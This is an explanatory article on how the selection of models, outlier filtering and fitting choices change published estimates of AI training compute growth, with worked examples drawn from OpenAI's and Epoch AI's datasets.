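# How the choice and grouping of models changes estimates of AI training compute growth

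## How a compute growth rate is fitted, and why the sample matters

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations performed in the final training run of a machine learning model. During training, a program repeatedly passes examples through the model, measures the error in its outputs, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to reduce that error. Bigger models and more data require more operations. The training compute of prominent models doubled roughly every 20 months before 2010 and has grown far faster since. The earlier rate was close to that of Moore's law, under which the density of transistors on a chip doubles every two years.

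Researchers track the growth of training compute partly because compute is unusually easy to quantify, as OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) noted when it named algorithms, data and compute as the three factors behind AI progress. Forecasters also extrapolate from the growth rate. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that maintains a public database of models, offered its 2024 growth rate as a baseline for what to expect next. But published rates differ, less because of how each model's compute is measured than because of which models are included.

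### Estimating the compute of one model

Analysts measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is a speed, in operations per second. Chips often do a multiplication and an addition in a single step, which analysts count as two FLOP. OpenAI used a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is the number of operations a machine running at 10^15 operations per second does in a day, or about 10^20 FLOP.

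Developers often train a model several times while they tune its settings, but papers seldom report the earlier runs. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) therefore counts only the final run, which understates the total compute a project used. This doesn't affect the estimated growth rate as long as the earlier runs' share of the total stayed steady over time, but the published record gives little way to check this.

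Many papers don't state training compute. Analysts can then work it out in two ways, both listed in the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI models.

One is to count operations. A forward pass turns an example into an output, and a backward pass works out how each parameter contributed to the error. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, because each layer needs two calculations of roughly forward-pass size, one for its own parameters and one to hand the error back to the layer before. Hence the factor of three in the formula from Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*:

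training compute = 3 × operations per forward pass × examples × epochs

An epoch is one full pass through the training data. For language models built on the transformer, now the dominant architecture, a forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). The formula for these models shortens to 6 × parameters × tokens × epochs.

For example, a forward pass of the original 2017 Transformer took about 3.1 × 10^8 operations per token, and training ran for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 × 10^9 tokens. Multiplying the operations per token by the number of tokens, and then by three, gives 7 × 10^18 FLOP. OpenAI had earlier estimated 0.089 petaflop/s-days for the same model, which is 7.7 × 10^18 FLOP, a tenth higher.

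The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = training time × number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of the advertised peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is always below one because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. OpenAI trained Image GPT, an image model, for about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. Epoch AI multiplied that time by the chip's peak of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 30% to get 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

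The assumed 30% utilisation is the least certain part of the hardware estimate. Epoch AI's database documentation, *Estimation*, puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30 to 50%, and Epoch AI prefers to count operations wherever a paper gives enough detail. The two methods agree fairly well where both are possible. For AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, OpenAI got 0.0054 petaflop/s-days by counting and 0.0058 from the hardware. OpenAI published both figures for five papers, and the widest gap was between 22 and 31 petaflop/s-days. Epoch AI made the same comparison for a few models and found that the two estimates differed by at most a factor of 1.7. Based on such evidence, Sevilla and colleagues expected most of their estimates to be right to within a factor of about two.

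Compute estimates for some newer models are uncertain by much more than a factor of two. Epoch AI now grades its estimates as "confident", "likely" or "speculative", with 90% intervals of 3x, 10x and 31x in either direction, respectively. Its GPT-4 estimate is graded "speculative" because it relies on second-hand reports of the model's training time and hardware.

### Fitting the line

Compute grows by multiplication, so analysts take its logarithm, which turns steady exponential growth into a straight line. With C for a model's training compute and t for its publication date in years, the equation is

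log10(C) = a + b·t

The intercept a sets the height of the line. The slope b is the growth rate, in orders of magnitude (OOMs, factors of ten) per year. The standard fitting method, least squares, picks the a and b that make the squared vertical distances between line and points add up to as little as possible. Writing y for log10(C) and a bar for an average over the sample, the slope comes out as

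b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

Because the numerator contains the term (t − t̄), a model's effect on the slope is proportional to its distance in time from the average date. A very large model from the middle of the period raises the whole line but hardly changes its slope, while the same model at either end can change the slope considerably.

People usually restate b as a yearly multiple, 10^b, or as a doubling time in months, 12·log10(2)/b, which is about 3.61/b. A slope of 0.6 means growth of 10^0.6, or about 4x a year, and a doubling time of 3.61/0.6, or about 6 months. OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months means a slope of 3.61/3.4 = 1.06, or about 11.5x a year, which OpenAI rounded to "roughly a factor of 10 each year".

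Rounding can make similar growth rates look different. Sevilla and colleagues round slopes to one decimal place and report 0.7 OOMs a year for all models from 2010 to 2022, but 0.6 if the period starts in 2012. Taken literally, those slopes mean growth of 5x and 4x a year. But the reported doubling times are 5.6 and 5.7 months, so the slopes are almost the same and fall on either side of 0.65.

With the conversions in hand, three headline figures can go side by side.

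| Source | Period | Rate as published | OOMs per year | Multiple per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2012 to 2018 | 3.4-month doubling | 1.06 | 11.5x | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 2010 to 2022 | about 6-month doubling | 0.6 | 4x | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | 2010 to May 2024 | 4–5x a year | 0.6 to 0.7 | 4–5x | 5.2 to 6 months |

The later two estimates are nearly the same rate in different units. OpenAI's is much higher, and the gap widens every year. Over five years, growth of 4x a year multiplies compute by about 1,000, while growth of 11.5x a year multiplies it by about 200,000.

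Sevilla and colleagues took their techniques for estimating compute from OpenAI's appendix, so differences in technique can't account for the different growth rates. All three analyses also fitted lines to the logarithm of compute. They differed in which models they included and which years they covered. OpenAI had 15 systems, all fairly well known and trained with a lot of compute for their time. The 2022 paper had 98 from 2010 onwards, and by 2024 Epoch AI had compute estimates for 333.

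### How much the data pin down the slope

With samples this small, chance could be part of the story. Analysts usually gauge it with a bootstrap. From a sample of n models, a program draws n at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some models turn up twice or more and others drop out. It refits the line to this new sample, and repeats the whole procedure, typically 1,000 times. The range that holds the middle 95% of the slopes is a 95% bootstrap interval. (The 2024 analysis mostly gives 90% intervals, which look tighter than 95% intervals on the same data would.)

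Sevilla and colleagues also allowed for errors in the compute estimates. In their bootstrap, they multiplied each estimate by a random factor between 1/2 and 2, drawn evenly on a log scale so that halving was as likely as doubling. This probably widened their intervals very little, because the factor has a standard deviation of only about 0.17 OOMs. Across 91 models spread evenly over ten years, it would typically move the slope by less than 0.01 OOMs a year. The paper's interval for its 91 models from 2012 to 2022 is 0.5 to 0.7 OOMs a year.

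Random errors in individual models' compute estimates mostly cancel, but errors that drift with time bias the fitted growth rate. If an analyst assumed constant utilisation while true utilisation doubled over ten years, hardware-based estimates would understate growth by 0.03 OOMs a year. Resampling the models would not reveal this error, because every resample contains the same drift.

When the interval on a growth estimate is wide, the slope is easier to interpret than the doubling time. For 13 game-playing systems, Sevilla and colleagues give a slope of 0.8 OOMs a year, with an interval from 0.0 to 1.1. The corresponding interval for the doubling time runs from −4.1 to 35.5 months, which makes no sense as a range. Doubling time is inversely proportional to the slope, so it grows without limit as a positive slope approaches zero and is negative when the slope is negative.

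A larger limitation is that the bootstrap only resamples models already in the sample. Epoch AI fitted growth rates to two groups of models from the same database over the same years. For notable models, roughly those that are heavily cited, set a benchmark record or are widely used, compute grew 4.1x a year, with a 90% interval from 3.7x to 4.6x. For models that ranked among the ten largest when they came out, it grew 5.3x a year, with an interval from 4.9x to 5.7x. The two results are consistent even though the intervals don't overlap, because each interval covers only the chance variation within one group, not the effect of choosing that group.

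### What the slope is a slope of

A fitted line tracks how the average log compute of the models in the sample changes over time. A selection rule that lowers this average by the same amount every year lowers the line's intercept but does not change its slope, which gives the growth rate. If the rule lowers the average more at one end of the period than at the other, the slope changes, even though the compute used to train each model is the same.

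A hypothetical example shows how much the make-up of the sample alone can change a fitted growth rate. Suppose a field has large projects and small ones, the small ones are always two OOMs below the large, and both groups grow at exactly 0.6 OOMs a year, or 4x. (Two OOMs is about the gap that Sevilla and colleagues found between the largest models after 2015 and the rest.) If half of the sample is small in every year, the average stays one OOM below the large projects and the fitted rate is 0.6. If the share of small projects instead rises steadily from zero to a half over ten years, the average starts level with the large projects and ends one OOM below them. It therefore rises by 5 OOMs while each group rises by 6, and the fitted rate is 0.5 OOMs a year, or 3.2x, with a doubling time of 7.2 months. If the share falls steadily from a half to zero over the same period, the fitted rate is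 0.7, or 5x.

The error in this example equals the gap between the groups multiplied by the yearly change in their shares, which is 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 OOMs a year. A larger sample wouldn't reduce it. Ten times as many models with the same yearly change in shares would give a narrower bootstrap interval around the same wrong rate.

Real datasets can drift in this way unintentionally. Sevilla and colleagues considered what would happen if they added less-cited papers to their dataset. These papers tend to describe experiments that use less compute, so adding them evenly across the years should change only the intercept. But recent obscure papers are easier to find than old ones, so more of the additions would come from later years, which would slightly lower the estimated growth rate before 2010.

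For recent years they expected the opposite, because training compute for the largest models in their data had been doubling more slowly than for the rest. Adding small models would give the faster-growing group more weight and shorten the average doubling time. The made-up field above doesn't show this effect because both of its groups grow at the same rate. When groups grow at different rates, the fitted slope depends on the proportions of large and small models, even if those proportions stay fixed over time.

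Some rules select models directly by training compute, for example by rank or by z-score, which is the number of standard deviations a model's log compute lies above or below the mean of models published around the same time. Criteria such as citations affect the sample's average compute only indirectly. In Epoch AI's two fits, compute grew 5.3x a year among models selected by compute rank and 4.1x a year among models selected by citations, benchmark records, wide use and similar criteria. Taken at face value, these rates imply that the ratio of compute between the ten largest models and the average notable model grew about 40-fold between 2010 and May 2024. A reader has reason to prefer the faster rate for estimating the size of the next record training run, and the slower rate for estimating the compute of a typical notable model.

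## Deciding which models enter the dataset

### OpenAI's fifteen systems

For its 2018 sample, OpenAI chose fifteen well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published information to estimate that compute. OpenAI deliberately selected systems by the same quantity whose growth it was measuring. It thought the compute used in a single large training run would be the best guide to how powerful the best models are, though it acknowledged that researchers still made important breakthroughs with little compute.

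OpenAI listed six results that used little compute but left them out of its analysis. One was the original Transformer, at 0.089 petaflop/s-days. The growth estimate depends heavily on which model is the end point. From AlexNet in September 2012 (0.0058 petaflop/s-days) to the Transformer in June 2017, compute rose about 15x, or 1.8x a year. From AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that DeepMind published in October 2017, it rose about 300,000x, or 12x a year. These two-point comparisons are not fitted trends, but they show how widely training compute varied among models published around the same time.

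Training compute varied widely even within machine translation. OpenAI estimated that training Seq2Seq, a 2014 translation model, took about 0.09 petaflop/s-days, while Google's 2016 translation system took 79, nearly 900 times as much. The 79 includes a guessed 32-fold allowance for the larger dataset used for the production version. The Transformer, another translation model, came out nine months after Google's 2016 system and used about as much compute as Seq2Seq.

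A rough refit suggests that OpenAI did not get its fast rate by leaving out low-compute results. OpenAI's post gives compute figures for twelve of the fifteen systems, including AlphaGo Zero, whose figure can be derived from the 300,000x ratio. Fitting a line to those twelve, dated by when each paper first appeared, gives nearly the published slope of 1.06 OOMs a year. The table shows the effect of changing the sample.

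| Sample | Systems | OOMs per year | Multiple per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems with a figure in OpenAI's post | 12 | 1.10 | 13x |
| The same, plus the Transformer | 13 | 0.94 | 9x |
| The same twelve, plus the five other cheap results | 17 | 1.24 | 17x |
| The same twelve, plus all six cheap results | 18 | 1.09 | 12x |
| The same twelve, without DQN | 11 | 0.99 | 10x |

The Transformer lowers the slope because it came late in the period and is far below the line. The other five low-compute results, which include word2vec (a method for representing words as vectors) and the first generative adversarial network (an image generator), are also below the line, but they raise the slope because they came early, from October 2013 to December 2014. When all six are added, the two effects cancel. OpenAI gave only upper bounds for four of the early results, and lower true values would steepen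 the line further.

OpenAI chose the six as examples, so they don't represent all the models it left out, and a fuller list with more ordinary papers from 2016 and 2017 would probably lower the slope. Still, Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.7 months for 31 milestone models from nearly the same years, close to OpenAI's 3.4. The period therefore seems to matter at least as much as the fame of the systems.

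OpenAI also applied its own rule loosely. Its calculations include DQN, a 2013 system that learned to play Atari games, at 0.000027 petaflop/s-days. That is about 200 times less than AlexNet had used a year earlier, and doesn't seem like a lot of compute for its time. Removing DQN lowers the slope by about 0.1 OOMs a year, which is a large change for one system.

In 2019 OpenAI extended the series back to 1959 with ten older headline results, starting with the perceptron, an early neural network. Compute doubled about every two years up to 2012. OpenAI aimed only for order-of-magnitude accuracy in these estimates, but errors of that size have little effect on a trend spanning half a century. If a line is drawn between two points 53 years apart, a tenfold error in one of them changes the slope by 0.02 OOMs a year, enough to turn a 24-month doubling time into 21 or 27 months. Sevilla and colleagues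 used different criteria to pick 19 models from before 2010 and got a doubling time of 21 months.

OpenAI read the longer series as evidence that "AI winters", periods when funding and interest dried up, had little effect on compute. The data are too sparse to support that conclusion. Ten papers in five decades is about one every five years, so a slump could easily fall between two of them.

### From milestone models to notable models

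Sevilla and colleagues selected models for importance and dropped the requirement that they use heavy compute. A milestone model, such as the Transformer, had to have a learning component, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to meet at least one notability criterion: more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important advance in the state of the art, or deployment in a notable context.

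Citations take years to accumulate, so the authors used their own judgement to select models from 2020 onwards. This puts the most subjective part of the selection at the end of the period, where models have the most leverage on the slope. If judgement favours famous models, and famous models are larger, the estimated slope will be too steep. The effect may be small. In a sample spread evenly over twelve years, making every model from the last two years 3x bigger adds about 0.035 OOMs a year. The effect would be somewhat larger in the real sample, which has more models from recent years.

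Epoch AI has since revised the criteria. Its *Epoch Database Guide*, last edited in February 2024, has no test based on training cost. Its *Large-Scale AI Models*, written when the notable set had passed 800 models, does include such a test, which its *Inclusion* defines as follows.

| Test | Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Epoch AI, early 2024 | Epoch AI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the art | Required of every model | Sufficient by itself | Sufficient by itself |
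| Citations | Over 1,000 | Over 1,000 | Over 5,000 |
| Use | Deployment in a notable context | Significant use | Over a million monthly users |
| Training cost | None | None | Over $1 million, or 1% of the costliest model if that is more |
| Judgement | Authors' choice from 2020 on | Historical relevance | Historical significance, staff discretion |

The cost test makes compute a selection criterion again. Few early models cost a million dollars to train, so the test mostly adds recent ones, and only those within two orders of magnitude of the costliest run. The higher citation threshold probably shifts the dataset in the same direction, since it removes cheap academic models that met the old threshold but not the new one. If anything, both changes should make a fitted line steeper.

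Nobody outside Epoch AI can easily tell when the changes took effect. Epoch AI's *Changelog* mentions neither change, and its FAQ still gives the threshold as 1,000 citations. The notable set also changes even when the rules stay the same. The 2024 guide describes a script that refreshed citation counts every month, so an old paper could cross the threshold at any time.

When a developer trains several sizes of the same model, Epoch AI also prefers to record only the version that used the most compute. Its earlier guide justified leaving the smaller versions out of statistical analyses on the grounds that one architecture would otherwise count too often. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, a list of the largest known models, gives 7.2 × 10^23, 6.3 × 10^24 and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for three versions of Meta's Llama 3. Averaging the logs of all three gives 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a seventh of the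 largest version's compute. If developers release families more often now than they did ten years ago, keeping only the largest version raises the recent end of the trend line more than the early end, which makes the line steeper.

The estimated growth rate for notable models has hardly changed, despite these revisions and a sample that more than tripled. It was 4.4x a year for the 2022 paper's 98 models, 4.1x for the 333 in Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, and 4.4x in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, updated in September 2025. These estimates differ by at most about 0.03 orders of magnitude a year. However, the three samples overlap heavily, so they aren't independent tests, and errors in opposite directions may have offset each other.

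That stability applies to the notable set, not to the whole database. The 2022 paper started from 123 models. Epoch AI's *Records* describes 3,731 models, of which 1,128 are notable and 1,429 have a training compute figure. Fitting a line to the full database means using a different selection rule, one much more sensitive to what Epoch AI's staff happened to find.

### Which way the known biases push

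Sevilla and colleagues discussed their dataset's biases in an appendix and said whether some of them should lengthen or shorten the estimated doubling time. Their regressions allow a partial check of these claims.

One of their claims was that subjective notability favours large, recent models and that including more of these lengthens the doubling time. At first sight this looks backwards, because large models at the end of the period should make the line steeper. The authors were presumably thinking of the slow growth they had found among the largest models themselves. Both effects exist, and which one wins depends on the dates. The paper fitted lines with and without its large-scale models, a group that it marked off by z-score:

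| Period | Doubling time, all models | Doubling time without large-scale models |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2022 | 5.6 months | 5.6 months |
| 2012 to 2022 | 5.7 months | 5.7 months |
| 2016 to 2022 | 6.7 months | 5.9 months |

Over the full period, the late arrival of large models steepens the fitted line and their slow growth flattens it, so the two effects cancel. From 2016 on, large models are present throughout, so they no longer raise one end of the line more than the other. Their slow growth then dominates, and including them lengthens the doubling time, as stated, although the bootstrap intervals for the two fits overlap widely. For September 2012 to December 2017, including them instead shortens the doubling time from 4.5 months to 3.7, because they all appear in the last part of the period.

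The same numbers are relevant to the authors' expectation that adding small models would shorten the recent doubling time. Removing the large models, which is an extreme way of giving more weight to small ones, shortens the doubling time after 2016 but doesn't change it over the longer periods.

New additions would also be more obscure than the smaller models already in the sample, probably trained with less compute, and mostly recent. The paper discusses the problem of recent papers being easier to find only for the decades before 2010, but it applies after 2010 as well. In June 2026, Epoch AI's full database had 283 language and vision models from 2010 to 2018, and 2,337 from 2018 on. Suppose that the extra papers use a tenth of the compute of the rest, and that their share of the sample rises from zero to a half over twelve years. The slope then falls by 0.04 OOMs a year, which turns 4.4x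 into 4.0x. So the claim that more small models would speed up the recent trend holds if the additions are spread evenly over the years and resemble the smaller models already in the sample, but it can fail if they are mostly recent and use less compute.

Sevilla and colleagues also noted that their data came mainly from academic publications, which leave out many commercial systems, and that some papers omit details such as training time. They did not say which way these omissions would bias the growth estimate. If the degree of secrecy stayed constant, it would affect only the intercept of the fitted trend. If companies became more secretive as their models grew, large models are missing from the later years and the fitted growth is too slow. Sevilla and colleagues listed undisclosed models as one possible reason for the apparent slowdown among the largest models between 2016 and 2022.

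They dismissed the bias towards papers in English because nearly all scientific research appears in English, which seems fair for 2022. Their references include Chinese language models such as PanGu-α and Yuan 1.0, both described in English. The assumption would be riskier today. Epoch AI reports that about a quarter of known large-scale models (over 10^23 FLOP) come from China, and it searched two leaderboards focused on Chinese models to find the biggest of these. Its list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes four from Chinese developers, among them ByteDance's Doubao-pro at 2.5 × 10^25. Missing such models would lower the slope for notable models but have little effect on a fit of record-setting runs, since none of the four comes close to the record.

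### Recent models with no compute estimate

A model that meets the criteria for notability is still left out of the fit if nobody can estimate its compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports 70 notable base models for 2023, of which 44 had a compute figure. Since 2010 the number of notable models with an estimate has grown by 18% a year and the total by 12%, which implies that the share with an estimate roughly doubled, from about a third to nearly two thirds. The bigger concern for an analyst is which models are now missing.

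Epoch AI identified 33 models that it believed had used more than 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. It gave no compute estimate for eight of them: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o1, o3 and Sora, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Veo 2 and Veo 3. It rated only nine of the remaining 25 estimates as high-precision.

When a developer disclosed too little about a model, Epoch AI estimated its training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fitted a curve relating compute to score, using models with known compute, and read off the compute that matched the model's score. It then took the median across benchmarks. When it tested the method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. One of the largest errors was for DeepSeek-V2, which the method estimated at 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

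Errors of a factor of 2.2 are a problem here because they are not random. Developers keep finding ways to get better scores from the same compute, so a curve fitted to older models increasingly overstates the compute of newer ones. Epoch AI declined to apply the method to Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason. It also left out reasoning models such as o1, which use extra compute while answering, because their scores may relate differently to training compute. These exclusions make the individual estimates more trustworthy but leave the dataset with fewer recent models.

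The estimates for closed models of 2025 are therefore a mixed lot:

| Model | Developer | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | High precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 5.0 × 10^25 | Speculative |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 3.4 × 10^25 | Low precision |

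The compute estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from Anthropic's remark that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars, which is consistent with anything from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

The largest run with a published Epoch AI estimate is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI still named it as the largest known run in a summary that included survey data from July 2026, so it had published no higher estimate after a year of closed releases.

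Outsiders have guessed at the training compute of 2026 models. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, assuming a 300-megawatt cluster with a peak of 4 × 10^20 operations per second ran for three months at 40% utilisation. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, on the same forum, gives the same total for what it calls "probably Mythos 5". The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs are assumptions about what a company of Anthropic's size could have run. Neither figure belongs in a regression, though they suggest how large a missing data point might be.

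How much the missing models matter depends on the length and size of the sample. For example, five missing models might all come from the very end of the period and each have ten times the compute that the fitted line would predict. Leaving them out of a sample of 333 models spread evenly over 14 years would lower the slope by a negligible 0.006 OOMs a year. Leaving them out of a sample of 30 models spread over three years would lower it by 0.2 OOMs a year, enough to turn 5x a year into about 3x. Secrecy can therefore distort fits to the last few years, which forecasters care about most, far more than fits to long periods.

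The missing models are not necessarily very large, however. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the news outlet Transformer, counted GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 among the models smaller than Grok 4. Omitting the same model can also bias two fits in opposite directions. If compute at the frontier grows 5x a year, as Epoch AI estimates for language models, a line through Grok 4 reaches 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026. If Mythos 5 used 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, it would fall below that line, and including it would pull the line down slightly. It would also be far above the average notable model, so adding it to the notable sample would make the line fitted to that sample steeper.

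Small models are also missing from the recent end of the dataset, because Epoch AI tries to add the most prominent releases within days, while lesser ones may take months. Until those are added, the newest part of the dataset contains too many large models, which makes the slope too steep. Secrecy about the largest models has the opposite effect on a fit to notable models. An analyst can avoid most of the lag by ending the sample several months before the download date, but waiting won't add models whose developers never disclose enough about them.

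## Removing models with unusually low compute

Sevilla and colleagues removed a few milestone models that had used very little compute, even though these models met every other criterion for the dataset, including advancing the state of the art. Compute was therefore a selection criterion, but only at the low end of the range.

### The rule and its effect

For each model, Sevilla and colleagues took the logarithm of its training compute and compared it with the logs of models published within 1.5 years of it, before or after. The comparison gives a z-score:

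z = (y − m) / s

Here y is the model's log compute, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of log compute among the models in the window. The authors removed every model with a z-score below −2.

The window is needed because compute rose by almost twenty orders of magnitude between 1952 and 2022. A model trained with 10^15 FLOP in 2020 would be unremarkable among models from the whole period, but tiny for 2020. *Descriptive Statistics-Based Methods for Outlier Detection in Time Series* makes the same point with a temperature of 75°F, which is ordinary over a year but very odd in January.

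The rule removed 5 of 123 models. The authors note that models with unusually low compute often came from fairly new domains, such as poker, the cooperative card game Hanabi, and simulated hide-and-seek. They kept models with unusually high compute because they wanted to study the models that push compute upwards. This doesn't explain why they needed to remove the low-compute models.

Five models is also not many more than chance would produce. If log compute followed a normal distribution within each window, about 2.3% of the 123 models, or roughly three, would have a z-score below −2. So a z-score that low doesn't show that a model is different in kind from its neighbours.

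The authors didn't publish a fit with the five models put back, but a rough calculation shows how much they could change the growth estimate. It starts with a sample shaped like theirs, with 20 models spread evenly over 2010 to 2015 and 79 over the next six years, and compute doubling every 5.6 months. It then adds five models, each with a thousandth of the compute that the trend line predicts.

| Date of the five added models | Doubling time after adding them |
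|---|---|
| Start of 2013 | 5.1 months |
| Start of 2019 | 5.8 months |
| Start of 2021 | 6.1 months |

All three results are inside the paper's 95% interval of 5.0 to 6.2 months. The direction of the effect depends on the dates, as it does with the low-compute results that OpenAI left out.

### Ambiguities in the published procedure

Anyone who tries to repeat the filtering will run into three problems. One is that the sources disagree on the width of the window. The paper's description of its methods gives 1.5 years on each side, but its table of definitions gives 2 years, as does a comment by Jaime Sevilla, the lead author, on the summary he and his colleagues posted on LessWrong. The difference is probably minor. At 0.6 OOMs a year, compute grows by 1.8 OOMs across the narrower window and by 2.4 across the wider one. This growth adds to the scatter, so the wider window gives a slightly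 larger standard deviation and z-scores slightly closer to zero.

The number of removed models is also inconsistent. In the revised version of the paper, the text gives five, but the figure that highlights them shows seven. The most likely explanation is that the authors redrew the figure after adding data. The figure showed five low outliers and 19 large-scale models in the first version, and seven low outliers and 20 large-scale models in the revised one. The revision also added a table that covers 83 models from 2016 to 2022, while the first version had 79 models.

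The remaining ambiguity is whether a model counts towards the mean and standard deviation it is compared with. This can matter much more, at least when the window holds few models. The methods text compares each model with "other models", which suggests that it doesn't count. But the table of definitions uses the mean of all systems published within two years of the paper in question, which would include the model itself.

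Suppose a window holds six models with log compute of 19, 19.5, 20, 20, 20.5 and 21. The candidate for removal has a log compute of 15, which means it used a hundred-thousandth of the typical compute.

- If the candidate doesn't count, the mean is 20 and the standard deviation is 0.71. The z-score is (15 − 20) / 0.71, or about −7.1.
- If it counts, it pulls the mean down to 19.3 and stretches the standard deviation to 2.0. The z-score is (15 − 19.3) / 2.0, or about −2.1.

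The analyst would remove the candidate under either method, but only narrowly under the second. A candidate at 17, with a thousandth of the typical compute, would score −4.2 if it were left out of the calculation and −1.97 if it were included, so the analyst would remove it in the first case and keep it in the second.

The paper's wording supports both readings. Anyone who reproduces the exclusions from the paper's public dataset should therefore run the filter both ways, with both windows, and state which version they used.

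### Why the rule fails in small windows

When a model counts in its own window, its z-score has a hard limit. Imagine n models, of which n − 1 have exactly the same log compute and one is lower by a distance d. The odd one drags the mean down by d/n, so it ends up (n − 1)d/n below the mean. The standard deviation, with the usual division by n − 1, works out as d/√n. Dividing one by the other gives

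largest possible |z| = (n − 1) / √n

The distance d cancels out, so the model's z-score can't go beyond this limit, however little compute the model used. Any scatter among the other models brings the score closer to zero. The teaching site Statistics By Jim gives the same formula in a warning about z-scores in small datasets.

In a window of five models, no score can be further than 1.79 from zero, so a −2 rule can never remove a model. With six models the limit is 2.04, which a score can reach only if the other five models have nearly identical compute. The worked example has seven models, so its limit is 2.27. A candidate in that example trained with a single operation would score −2.26.

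The effect of counting a model in its own window depends on how many other models the window contains. The table uses a window of 1.5 years either side of the model and the paper's counts of models that survived the filter. The last column shows how far below its neighbours a model must be for the rule to remove it, measured in standard deviations of those neighbours. If the model weren't counted in its own window, this figure would be 2 in every row.

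| Period | Models | Typical number in a window | Lowest possible z-score | Distance needed for removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2009 | 19 | 1 | None, or far above −2 | Removal impossible |
| 2010 to 2015 | 20 | 10 | −2.8 | 2.9 |
| 2016 to early 2022 | 79 | 39 | −6.1 | 2.1 |

Whether a model counts hardly matters in the latest period, which has most of the data. Before 2010, the filter has essentially no effect. There are only 19 models in those 58 years, or about one every three years. They aren't evenly spaced, but the rule could remove one only if at least six fell within about three years. The 21-month doubling time for that era therefore comes from a practically unfiltered sample, while the later rates come from a filtered one.

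Leaving the model out of its own window doesn't fix the problem in the early period. A model with no neighbours can't be compared with anything, and one neighbour isn't enough to calculate a standard deviation. With two, the result is close to arbitrary. If they have log compute of 14.0 and 14.2, their standard deviation is only 0.14, so a third model at 13.8 gets a z-score of −2.1, and the rule would remove it for using half as much compute as its neighbours.

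In a crowded window, low models can keep one another from being removed, an effect statisticians call masking. If the worked example has two candidates at 15 instead of one, and both are counted, the mean falls to 18.75, the standard deviation grows to 2.4, and each candidate scores −1.6. Neither is removed, though either would have been if it had been alone. This could easily happen here, since several groups often take up a new game or task at about the same time. Very large models mask low ones too. Adding two models at 23 to the original six raises the mean, but it increases the scatter enough to lower the cut-off from 18.6 to 17.7.

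Finally, the window is one-sided at the end of the dataset. A model from the last month has only older neighbours, which are about nine months older on average. At a growth rate of 0.6 OOMs a year, their mean is about 0.45 OOMs below the trend at that date. A low-compute model therefore looks less unusual than it would in the middle of the period, so the filter is most lenient at the recent end, where such a model lowers the estimated slope the most.

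### Choosing the threshold by eye

The authors looked at the plot, decided which models were outliers, and then chose a threshold of −2 to pick those models out automatically. They chose their threshold for large-scale models, 0.76, in the same way.

The z-scores are not evidence that the five models are a separate category, because the authors had already separated those models when they set the cut-off. Choosing outliers by looking at a plot also makes the fit look tidier than the data, because people tend to pick the points furthest from the apparent line. A line fitted without those points has less scatter around it and a narrower bootstrap interval.

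Removing models with unusually low compute distorts the growth rate much less. A written rule, even one chosen after the fact, lets other people treat new data the same way, which they couldn't do with a selection made by eye. A round number like −2 also leaves less room for tuning than 0.76 does. And five models in a sample of this size can have only a limited effect on the slope, as the calculation above shows.

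One reader of Sevilla and colleagues' LessWrong post pointed out that the dataset lacked a lot of research, including work aimed specifically at smaller models, and suspected that a slightly different sample could lead to wildly different conclusions. Sevilla replied that they had tried changing which papers they excluded and that it "didn't significantly change" what they found. That is reassuring about the five exclusions, but he gave no figures, and his reply doesn't answer the reader's main worry, which was about models that never got into the dataset. Sevilla and colleagues later published a table of results under different cut-offs for the threshold at the top of the range, and a similar table for the bottom would have taken little extra work.

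### Models that are small on purpose

The only published comparison with and without the low-compute models uses an earlier version of the same dataset, and it shows a larger effect. In *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021), Lennart Heim, a co-author of the 2022 paper, analysed 57 models from 2012 to mid-2021. He found a doubling time of 6.2 months without the low-compute models and about 7 months with all models included. These are growth rates of 3.8x and 3.3x per year, a difference that compounds to a factor of about two every five years.

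Heim said that only one or two of these efficient models were involved. Because the sample was small, that could be enough to slow the trend this much. In a sample of 45 models spread evenly over the same nine and a half years, two models at the very end would have this effect if each used about 600 times less compute than the trend line predicts.

Heim was also uneasy about leaving such models out. Developers had begun building models that need little computing power, so that they could run on phones and other small devices. He didn't know how a compute trend should treat these models, but he thought "ignoring them cannot be the answer".

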